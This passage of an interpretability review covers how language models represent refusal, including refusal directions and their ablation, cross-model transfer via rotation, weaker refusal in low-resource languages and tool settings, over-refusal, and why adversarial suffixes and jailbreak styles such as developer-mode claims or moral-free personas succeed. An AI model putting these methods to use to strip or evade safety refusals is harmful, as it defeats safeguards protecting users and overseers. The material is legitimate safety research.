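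The separation between harmfulness and refusal doesn't seem limited to one model. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions differ most in the late layers. Harmfulness may also have several parts, since Zhao and colleagues found that its direction varied more across types of harm than the refusal direction did.

Some of this structure forms before safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, an exploratory report, found that directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished chat model, while directions from after pretraining had a much larger one. This is consistent with the pretraining run's strong influence on which jailbreaks work, but it does not establish that the two are connected.

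### One control and many kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, such as those that are incomplete or call for an ability the model lacks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had a similarity of about 0.95 or more. But adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which refused about half of the test prompts with or without it.

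Joad and colleagues conclude that the different directions act as a single control over whether a model refuses. Their evidence is somewhat limited, because smaller differences between directions disappear once a model refuses nearly every prompt.

The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced a reply that an AI is unable to steal money from an old lady. All the refusals sampled for this direction in Gemma cited the model's limitations, while the same kind of direction in Llama 3 8B most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

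The ablation results were less uniform. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any one kind of refusal removed at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while ablating a direction computed from all 11 kinds together removed 81%. In Qwen, the single directions removed between 1% and 74%, and the combined one removed 87%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results. They also fit poorly with another test by Joad and colleagues, in which ablating a safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals but left about 30 to 50% of the refusals for other reasons. The combined direction's effect is good evidence that the kinds of refusal have something in common, but the low figures for single directions need confirmation.

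Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find what the kinds of refusal share. These auxiliary networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each kind, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best separated refused prompts from harmless prompts that the model answered. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. The other features appeared on only some lists and often matched a style of refusal, such as curt replies that the model doesn't understand or repeated legal disclaimers. The lists may overlap this much partly because ten of the 11 kinds were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts.

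The 11 kinds also differ in topic, which could make their directions look more distinct than the refusals are. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of closely matched prompts. Each set contained a request about something the model couldn't know, a harmful request, and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

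Directions this similar have a large common part. Two directions of length 1 with a similarity of 0.75 each have a projection of √((1 + 0.75) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.94 onto the direction midway between them, and a remaining part of length about 0.35 at right angles to it. Son and colleagues found that the components specific to each kind became distinct mainly in the last layers, where they were associated with words about uncertainty or about law and privacy. They suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

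The common part helped classifiers transfer from safety refusals to knowledge refusals more than the reverse. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations recognised knowledge refusals 80 to 86% of the time, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right about safety refusals only 58 to 63% of the time, not far above chance. A method that controls one kind of refusal may therefore miss much of another.

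*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) extends the argument for separate mechanisms by dividing the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into two groups of features, one linked to harmful content and the other to questions about the model itself. The two groups' effects were most distinct at layer 20, and the paper interprets the pattern across layers as evidence for two circuits rather than two detectors that feed a shared circuit. At layer 31, however, ablating the harmful-content features also affected refusals of questions about the model. The same ablation changed first-person refusals into impersonal warnings, which suggests that these late features partly control phrasing.

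### Refusal in languages the model handles badly

Testing a model in several languages can show whether different inputs trigger the same refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a refusal direction from one language generally worked in others, as long as the model reliably refused in the source language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended their experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen 2.5 14B.

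The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered in each language, before and after ablation of a direction computed from one of the languages.

| Source of ablated direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
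| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model answered most of those requests anyway. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing each increase by the largest increase possible:

effect = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Ablating the English direction has an effect of (0.977 − 0.879) ÷ 0.121 ≈ 0.81 on Bashkir requests. Ablating the Bashkir direction has an effect of −1.30 on them, which is negative because the model refused more often after the ablation. Ablating the Tajik direction has an effect of zero on Tajik requests.

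Ivanova concludes that directions from poorly aligned languages, in which the model seldom refuses, do not reliably control refusal in any language. The Tajik direction does have an effect of about 0.63 on Belarusian requests, but neither the Tajik nor the Belarusian direction controls refusal even in its own language.

This is less surprising given how the direction is computed. Subtracting the activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones can isolate refusal only if the model refuses the harmful ones. When it answers nearly all of them, the difference may mostly reflect the topics of the instructions. The model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests much less clearly in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. The choice of layer may also matter, since the Bashkir direction was nearly at right angles to the English one at the layer used for the experiment but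 resembled it more at later layers.

Adding the English refusal direction lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model has some ability to refuse in these languages, but harmful requests rarely trigger it. The experiment tested only one model. Ivanova is not a native speaker of either language and checked the machine translations using knowledge of related languages, so some requests may have lost part of their meaning.

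### What the competing pictures predict

If refusal always depends on a single mechanism that similar inputs trigger in every model, a jailbreak that avoids triggering it in one model should often do so in others, and most failures would be shared. If refusal instead depends on many mechanisms that each contribute part of the effect, models can depend on them to different degrees. A jailbreak might then block the mechanisms that matter most in one model but not those that matter most in another, which would produce model-specific failures.

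The evidence best fits several routes to refusal with a largely common final stage. That common stage would explain why adding directions from very different kinds of refusal has similar effects, and why ablating a combined direction removes most refusals. A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and often doesn't refuse requests in Bashkir even though it still can, which separate earlier routes would explain.

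On this view, models that each have a single refusal gate could still fail on different inputs, because the steps leading to the gate could differ. Adding or ablating a refusal direction mainly tests the final stage, so two models could respond the same way to both tests and still fail on different jailbreaks.

If refusal in a model depends on a single direction, the projection of the model's activations onto that direction should predict quite accurately which inputs it refuses. If refusal depends on several mechanisms, some jailbreaks should succeed even when the projection is high, and the model should refuse some inputs even when the projection is low.

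## Do different models represent refusal in the same way?

Most of the open models that researchers have examined each have a direction that affects refusal. These models might all refuse by the same mechanism, or by different mechanisms that happen to respond to the same test. Comparing the directions number by number can't show which is true, because the meaning of each number depends on the network it comes from.

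### Each network has its own coordinates

Two networks can give the same outputs while arranging their internal vectors differently, so their refusal directions can look unrelated. This difference is also a likely reason why attacks on those vectors rarely transfer.

Suppose model A has the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example. Model B stores the same information as A, but rotated 90° anticlockwise, so (*x*, *y*) in A becomes (−*y*, *x*) in B. B's refusal direction is then (−0.8, 0.6). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, yet the two models refuse exactly the same requests.

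Model A represents a request as (5, 2), and model B represents it as (−2, 5), the same vector rotated by a quarter-turn. In each model, the vector's projection onto that model's refusal direction is 4.6. Ablating A's direction in B leaves (−3.68, 2.76), whose projection onto B's direction is still 4.6, so B would keep refusing. Rotating A's direction by the same quarter-turn gives B's direction, and ablating that in B reduces the projection to zero.

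With real networks, researchers have to estimate the rotation. They run the same inputs through both models and find the rotation that brings the two sets of activations closest together. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes analysis, finds the matrix *R* that minimises

‖*XR* − *Y*‖

where each row of *X* is one model's activation for an input and the same row of *Y* is the other model's. *R* may only rotate or reflect, so it preserves all lengths and angles. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, the method needs paired inputs and activations of the same size, and it assumes that the relation between the two models is linear.

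*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a different language separately. Applying a rotation raised the share of activations correctly matched between two models from 0.2% to 88.7%.

More flexible maps between two models' activations can fit them more closely, but they give weaker evidence that the models represent refusal in the same way. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) note in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that a flexible map could produce the second model's refusal direction from any starting direction. A rotation has much less freedom to do this.

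### Borrowing a direction from another training run

Chang and colleagues used this method on twelve of their 1-billion-parameter models. These came from three pretraining runs on the same data, with four post-training seeds each. All twelve had a direction that affected refusal. Ablating a model's own direction raised its non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. Ablating a random direction, which they tried in three of the models, changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

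Models from the same run had almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. For models from different runs, the average was −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. As the example of models A and B shows, this doesn't necessarily mean that the models in each run learned a different way of refusing.

The researchers then ablated directions borrowed from other models. They measured the effect as

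relative rise = (rate with borrowed direction ablated − rate before) ÷ (rate with own direction ablated − rate before)

A relative rise of 1 means that ablating the borrowed direction works as well as ablating the model's own. For example, one model's non-refusal rate was 0.234 before ablation and 0.954 with its own direction ablated. Ablating a rotated direction from another run gave a relative rise of 0.787, which corresponds to a non-refusal rate of about 0.80.

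| Source of the borrowed direction | Average relative rise | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same run, different post-training seed, not rotated | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| Different run, not rotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| Different run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| Different run, rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

Chang and colleagues had decided in advance that a rotated direction should reach at least 0.5 and beat the mismatched rotation by at least 0.3, and it did both in 11 of the 12 models. The result was similar on jailbreak prompts, where ablating a rotated direction raised the average non-refusal rate from 0.489 to 0.938, and ablating the model's own direction raised it to 0.963.

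This is good evidence that the runs share something that isn't apparent from the raw directions, but it doesn't show that the rotated direction is the same as the model's own. Three rotated directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to any of the target model's candidate directions had relative rises of 0.90 to 1.20, while three with a similarity above 0.9 reached only 0.59 to 0.79. The high values may reflect a ceiling, since a model that already answers nearly everything can't answer much more, but that doesn't explain why the closely matching directions did worse.

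The fit also depends on the tokens of the chat format, which are the same in every prompt and supplied about half of the 12,691 pairs of activations. When the researchers left these tokens out, the similarity between the rotated directions and those of the first run's models fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. For these models, the transfer may therefore depend largely on how the two runs process the chat format.

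The mix of instructions used in the fit is another reason for caution. Half were harmful and half were harmless, so a rotation that fits well will tend to line up the difference between the two groups, and that difference is the refusal direction. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports that refusal carried over between eight pairs of models, most of them from different families, with only harmless prompts from the receiving model. This makes it less likely that the mix of instructions fully explains the match.

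### The same prompt, different projections

Projections are easier to compare than directions. Each is a single number measured along the model's own direction, so comparing them requires no rotation. If two runs differed only in their coordinates, their projections would be perfectly correlated across prompts.

Different models do not represent refusal in the same way. At the layer and token that Chang and colleagues had chosen in advance, the projections of two models over the jailbreak prompts had an average correlation of 0.96 if the models came from the same run and 0.56 if they came from different runs. Non-refusal rates in different runs of this recipe were more strongly correlated, at about 0.81, so some of the variation in projections must have little effect on whether the model refuses.

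To find out which differences matter, the researchers compared pairs of models from different runs. For each prompt, they subtracted one model's projection from the other's, then did the same with the non-refusal rates. If the direction helps explain why the models fail on different prompts, the model with the larger projection should usually refuse more. They correlated the two differences and reversed the sign, so that a positive value fits the explanation.

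The correlation between differences in projection and which model fails more was 0.36 at the layer and token chosen in advance. An exploratory search over other positions found a stronger correlation at the last token of the prompt in layer 13 of these 16-layer models. A search like this can turn up a high value by luck, so a second test compared the two positions on 72 pairs of models from the other 24 data recipes. The correlation was 0.575 at the new position and 0.306 at the original one, and at the new position it was at least 0.5 in 21 of the 24 recipes. A correlation of 0.575 means that differences in projection account for about a third of the variance (0.575² ≈ 0.33).

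The projection contains information about the coming refusal that the model's output scores don't yet show at the same point. Chang and colleagues tested whether the projection only reflected a decision the model had already made. They converted the activation at that point directly into scores for the next token and calculated how strongly those scores favoured a refusal. This measure had a weaker link to refusal, at 0.349, and controlling for it lowered the projection's link only to 0.528.

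One planned comparison failed, probably because the harmfulness direction reflected how the instructions ended more than what they asked for. The researchers computed this direction at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness most clearly represented. In 71 of 75 runs, the identity of that token explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the projections. A likely reason is that 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The refusal direction was less affected, and its link was still 0.580 after the researchers removed the effect of the last token.

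### Giving one model another's projections

To test whether projections cause the differences in failures, Chang and colleagues changed them while a model was generating its replies. They first shifted the projection by the same amount on every prompt. Lowering it by two standard deviations increased one model's average non-refusal rate from 0.484 to 0.741, and raising it by the same amount reduced the rate to 0.214.

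They then changed model M's projection by a different amount for each prompt, so that it matched the projection in model O, which came from another pretraining run. They measured each projection in standard deviations from that model's average. If a prompt's projection was 0.5 standard deviations above average in M and 0.3 below average in O, they lowered M's projection by 0.8. The edit used only M's refusal direction, so it didn't depend on a rotation.

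If projections explain why the runs fail on different prompts, the edited model M′ should fail more like O. The measure is

closure = (*r*(M′, O) − *r*(M, O)) ÷ (*r*(M, M₂) − *r*(M, O))

where *r* is the corrected correlation between two vulnerability profiles and M₂ is another model from M's own run. A closure of 0 means that the edit brought M no closer to O. A closure of 1 means that M′ and O are as similar as two models from one run. In the first three pairs, the correlation with O rose from about 0.82 to about 0.90, while M and M₂ correlated at about 0.984. That gives 0.08 ÷ 0.164 ≈ 0.49.

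The average closure was 0.492 over all twelve pairings of an edited model with a model from another run, and individual pairings ranged from 0.395 to 0.622. The edit barely changed how often the models failed overall. When the researchers assigned O's projections to the wrong prompts, the closure was −1.229, so the edited models became much less like O. The same edit at the layer and token they had originally chosen produced a closure of only 0.029.

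This is the most direct test so far of whether runs differ in the steps that produce the refusal signal or in the steps that turn it into a refusal. The edit leaves M's refusal direction and all later layers unchanged, and replaces only the strength of the signal that each prompt produces. It closed about half of the gap. It should have closed nearly all of it if the runs differed only in how they produce the signal, and almost none if they differed only in what happens afterwards.

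The other half could come from later layers, other directions, or signals at other tokens. The half that did move is also somewhat uncertain, because although M clearly responds to the new values, O may itself rely partly on other signals that rise and fall with its projection. The experiment also covers only one data recipe, one small model size and one place in the network.

### Refusal in other architectures

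A rotation can also transfer refusal between networks with different architectures. Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers, which are built around attention heads. State-space models instead keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token.

Bosco and Srinivasan trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, and rotated it to fit the activations of Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. The rotated classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly, even when the two sets had matching sentence structure and wording. When the hardest category of prompts was held out for testing, it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% of the time, compared with 78% for a classifier trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. With a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts, the figure was 33%, which is below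 chance.

Ablating a rotated refusal direction made the receiving model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The effect was strong between the transformer and the state-space model. It was weaker in RWKV-6, which has a different kind of running memory, and at the attention layers of Zamba2, which combines transformer and state-space designs.

Bosco and Srinivasan had to compute the direction in a different place in each architecture. They got a usable direction only from a layer's output before the model added it to the activation. This was the output of attention in a transformer, and the output of the block that updates the summary in Falcon-Mamba. Two models might therefore seem to have different mechanisms because a researcher looked in the wrong place in one of them.

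Perfect scores on plainly harmful and harmless prompts are still weak evidence of performance on jailbreaks, which are designed to be hard to classify. Chang and colleagues' runs also shared a direction that worked after rotation, but they differed on many individual jailbreaks.

### Mistaken refusals

Models may have more in common when they refuse harmful requests than when they refuse harmless ones by mistake. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied mistaken refusals of ordinary tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. For each task, they computed one direction for refusals of harmful requests and another for mistaken refusals. They then measured how much of each set a single direction could capture, where 100% means the directions for all tasks are parallel.

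| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

These figures are shares of a set of directions, so a figure of about three quarters doesn't mean that one direction controls that share of a model's refusals. The three models have similar figures for harmful requests. For mistaken refusals, Llama differs from the other two models, whose figures change little between the two kinds of refusal. The directions for the two kinds are also less similar in Llama (a cosine similarity of 0.67) than in Gemma (0.90).

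In Llama, ablating the direction for harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 65% to 20% and mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%. The two kinds of refusal therefore overlap even in Llama, the model where they differ most.

Some of the scatter among mistaken refusals may be noise. These refusals are rare, and the data include only 13 for sentiment analysis and 18 for translation. A direction computed from so few examples is partly random, which makes a set of directions look more scattered than they are.

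### Refusal in agents

The largest apparent differences between model families come from a study of agents, models that can act through software tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same requests in plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10 to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

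The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model from the chat prompts and ablated it. They computed a second direction from the prompts with tools and compared the two. Finally, for harmful requests that had led to unsafe tool calls, they reset the projection onto the refusal direction to its value in plain chat.

| Model | Harmful chat requests refused, before and after ablation | Cosine similarity of chat and tool directions | Unsafe calls prevented by resetting the projection |
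|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68%, 33% | 0.39 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 49%, 33% | 0.77 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71%, 59% | 0.21 | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78%, 94% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66%, 100% | 0.80 | 90% |

Ablation made three models refuse less, as Arditi and colleagues had found in their 13 models, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Taken at face value, these opposite effects in different model families would be hard to reconcile with a common mechanism.

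There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Arditi and colleagues accept a direction only if ablating it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.1. Gupta, Saha and colleagues chose the layer by a different rule, and only Command R's direction met this limit. The divergence was 1.59 for Qwen's direction and 11.34 for Gemma's, and none of the layers they considered in Mistral or Gemma would have passed. Ablating Gemma's original direction mostly produced gibberish, so the 100% comes from a modified version. General damage is less likely to explain Qwen's result, because ablating a random direction left its refusal rate at 78%. Even so, a direction from another layer might have behaved normally.

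The strength needed to steer the models also varied, from 7 in Mistral to about 18,500 in Gemma, mostly because some models have much larger activations than others. The researchers set the strength to the gap between a model's average projections on harmful and harmless prompts. This gap scales with the model's activations, so the raw numbers can't be compared directly across models.

Comparing the refusal directions for chat and tool prompts gives better evidence that model families differ. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the direction stayed much the same when tools were available, but the signal along it weakened. In Command R and Llama, the direction itself changed a good deal, and in Llama the average signal along the chat direction hardly fell. Presenting a request with tools may therefore get past refusal in different ways in different models. The prompts with tools were also worded differently,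 so the tools may not be the only cause of these changes.

In all five models, a lower projection predicted an unsafe tool call. But resetting the projection mostly stopped the models from calling tools at all, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe. In this setting, the direction has more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

### Further training can move the direction

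Differences between model families could come from pretraining, architecture or safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) show in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* how much later training alone can change a model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in succession on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions.

They compared three ways of doing this. The first used only the task data. The second added 500 safety examples, mostly refusals, for the model to imitate. The third used the same 500 examples but trained the model to keep its original output scores on them, which is called distillation. The table gives averages over three task orders. The last column shows the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers ablated the model's current refusal direction.

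| Model and training | Cosine similarity to original direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral, imitation | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
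| Llama, imitation | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

All versions of a model started from the same weights, so their coordinates should be similar enough to compare directions without a rotation. In Mistral, the direction turned by about 43 degrees when fine-tuning made the model less safe and by about 44 degrees when imitation made it much safer, so the size of the turn doesn't show whether a model has become safer. The negative figure for Mistral means that ablation slightly increased refusals, but that version refused only 15% of the harmful prompts in this test before ablation.

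After imitation, Llama refused essentially every harmful prompt in the ablation test, and ablating its refusal direction removed only 6% of those refusals. After distillation on the same examples, ablation removed 71%. The difference held when the researchers repeated one task order with three seeds. In a single test on Gemma 2 9B, ablation removed 15% of refusals after imitation and 59% after distillation.

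Imitation may have taught Llama to refuse through something that this direction doesn't capture. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that another direction or layer could still account for the refusals, since they used the same layer throughout. Several signals may also have contributed all along, with training strengthening the others enough to cause refusal without this one. That would fit with the model refusing more readily in general. On one benchmark, its refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

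### A common mechanism, or several?

If two networks were exact rotations of each other, they would fail on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues' runs fail on different prompts despite having the same data and safety training, so they must differ in more than their coordinates. If different models share a refusal mechanism, then only part of the network is equivalent between them.

In those runs, the shared part is probably close to the final control over refusal. A rotated direction usually removes refusal almost as well as a model's own, but how strong a signal a given prompt produces depends on the run. Replacing that signal accounts for about half of the difference in failures. Results from state-space models suggest that a similar control develops in networks with very different internal structures, at least for plainly harmful requests.

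Some of the differences that arise when safety training or the setting changes are better explained by different kinds of mechanism than by the same mechanism in different coordinates. Two versions of Llama 3 refused nearly all harmful prompts, but one depended heavily on its measured refusal direction and the other hardly at all. Different coordinates can't explain this, because the researchers computed the direction separately for each version. They also can't explain why some models' refusal direction changed when tools became available. Ablation had opposite effects in different model families, but this is much weaker evidence of different mechanisms because of how the directions were chosen. The range of steering strengths is hardly evidence at all.

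These two explanations may therefore apply to different comparisons. Chang and colleagues' twelve models all learned to refuse from the same examples, which made them unlikely to develop different kinds of mechanism. Changing the safety examples had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than changing the pretraining run did, but the researchers didn't exchange projections between models trained on different examples. If such an exchange closed much less than half of the gap, that would suggest that different safety data change the mechanism itself, not just how strongly each prompt triggers it.

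## Why does an input get past refusal in one model but not in another?

Suppose models A and B each refuse a request when its projection onto the model's refusal direction is at least 2, and a certain harmful request has a projection of 5 in both. Adding a paragraph of text to the request lowers the projection by 4 in A and by 1 in B, so A ends up at 1 and answers, while B ends up at 4 and refuses. The models have the same threshold, but the added text changes their projections by different amounts. Some other text might lower the projection by 1 in A and by 4 in B, in which case B would answer and A would refuse.

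A third model, C, has the same gate, but the plain request's projection starts at 7. The text lowers the projection by 4, as it did in A, but C still refuses because 3 is above the threshold. C is more robust than A because it has more margin, and it will resist most texts that get past A. B also resists this text, but it has no more margin than A, so other texts may get past it easily.

The same jailbreak produces a stronger refusal signal in some models than in others, even when the models were pretrained separately on the same data. This doesn't explain how a text must change a model's activations to get past refusal, or whether all jailbreaks change them in the same way.

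### What a successful suffix does

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the first of these questions in four chat models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they searched for a suffix 100 times with different seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, making 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the responses, and a person who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

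Some requests gave way to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on the request it was made for and succeed on others. To explain these differences, the researchers computed three measures from the activations:

- The starting projection is how far the activation for the plain request points along the refusal direction. The paper's term is refusal connectivity.
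- The push is how much the suffix lowers that projection.
- The sideways shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. The paper's term is orthogonal shift.

In the earlier example, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request has the activation (4, 5), so its starting projection is 6.4. If a suffix changes the activation to (3, 2), the projection falls to 3.4, so the push is 3.0. The activation has moved by (−1, −3), a distance of √10. The sideways shift is the part of this movement perpendicular to the refusal direction, and its length is √(10 − 3²) = 1.

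Ball, Hasrati and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each measure affects the odds of success, meaning the chance that the model answers divided by the chance that it doesn't. They allowed for other reasons why some requests are easier and some suffixes stronger. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the logarithm of the odds when a measure rises by one standard deviation.

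| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting projection | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push clearly affects success in all four models. If a combination of request and suffix has a 1% chance of success, a push one standard deviation larger raises that chance to about 2.8% in Llama 3.2 and about 27% in Llama 2, with the other measures at their averages.

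The starting projection has the expected effect in three of the models, where requests that evoke refusal more strongly are harder to jailbreak. The figure for Llama 3.2 is not statistically significant. The very large figure for Vicuna may be partly an artefact, because the analysis included all 100 requests and Vicuna answers some of them without a suffix.

When Ball, Hasrati and colleagues analysed each measure separately, the starting projection mattered only in Vicuna. This is likely because a request with a higher starting projection also has more room to drop. If suffixes push such requests further, the effects of the starting projection and the push partly cancel unless the analysis includes both.

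When analysed on its own, the sideways shift raised the odds of success in every model. Once the push was included, the shift's effect was small, and it changed sign in Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that disturb the activations a lot probably move them in many directions at once, so a large sideways shift often comes with a large push.

How similar two requests were in meaning predicted very little about whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. The researchers measured similarity both from the model's own activations and with a separate program that compares sentences. Both measures had a statistically significant effect in every model, but with 990,000 combinations even a tiny effect can be significant. The activation measure explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and the separate program's measure at most 0.6%.

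These are correlations, but in follow-up experiments, modest deliberate changes to some of the quantities shifted success rates somewhat in the predicted direction.

The example of models A, B and C fits the results best in Qwen and worst in Llama 3.2. In Llama 3.2, the three measures explained only 19% of the variation, while unmeasured differences between requests and between suffixes accounted for another 47%. Refusal in that model may depend on more than one direction, or the direction the researchers used may capture it poorly.

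The push also depends on the combination of request and suffix, because the same suffix can lower one request's projection a lot and another's hardly at all. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models from separate pretraining runs differ most in which template works for which request.

### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but not back

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also took suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried them on Qwen, then did the reverse, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Llama 3.2 very rarely answered when given Qwen's suffixes, while Qwen answered more often when given Llama 3.2's.

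The simplest explanation for the asymmetry is that Qwen is easier to break. Qwen's own suffixes also worked on it far more often than Llama 3.2's did on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 would then be like model C in the opening example, so the asymmetry doesn't show that the two models have different weaknesses.

For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression gave results similar to those for Qwen's own suffixes. The coefficients for the transferred suffixes were −1.26 for the starting projection, 1.34 for the push and 0.53 for the sideways shift. A suffix made on another model seems to get past Qwen in the same way as one made on Qwen, although the measures explained 35% of the variation for transferred suffixes, compared with 69% for Qwen's own.

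In the other direction, no coefficient was statistically significant, and the one for the push was negative. The researchers attribute this to the very low success rate. When hardly any attempts succeed, almost any pattern among the successes could be chance. The problem is visible in the fitted equation, which puts the chance of success for an average combination below one in ten billion. The lack of a significant result is therefore no reason to think that the push doesn't matter in Llama 3.2, where it had a clear effect when the suffixes were Llama 3.2's own.

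### Recognising jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind

Adversarial suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak, and a persona or a translation might get past refusal in some other way. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) compared 35 attack methods. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 300 harmful requests, and tried them on five open models.

The models differed in which method worked best:

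| Model | Most successful method | Success rate | Median over methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Presenting the request as an encyclopedia article | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claiming that the model is in a developer mode | 40% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dictating how the reply must begin | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Dictating how the reply must begin | Over 60% | 10% |
| Ministral 8B | A persona without moral limits | Over 90% | 26% |

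To find out whether these methods have something in common inside the model, Kirch and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activation at the prompt's last token whether the model would give a harmful answer. On new attempts using methods seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

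The researchers then left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data, tested the probe on it, and repeated this for each of the ten. Average accuracy was only 41 to 51% for Qwen, depending on the kind of probe, and 47 to 64% for Gemma and the two Llama models, but 74 to 79% for Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, and that a defence against known jailbreaks may not work on new ones.

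This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy depends on where a probe draws the line between success and failure. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2, so a probe that predicted success for every attempt with an unfamiliar method would be right at most 14% of the time, and one that always predicted failure would be right at least 86% of the time, though neither can tell successful attempts from failed ones. An unfamiliar style of prompt could shift all the activations enough to put them on the wrong side of the line. A better test would be whether the probe ranks successful attempts with the new method above unsuccessful ones.

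The probes also detected something that isn't tied to particular jailbreak methods. When Kirch and colleagues changed the activations in the way that their most effective probes associated with failed jailbreaks, harmful answers to requests containing no jailbreak fell from 21% to about 5%, averaged over the five models. The researchers say that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

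### Undoing one jailbreak with another

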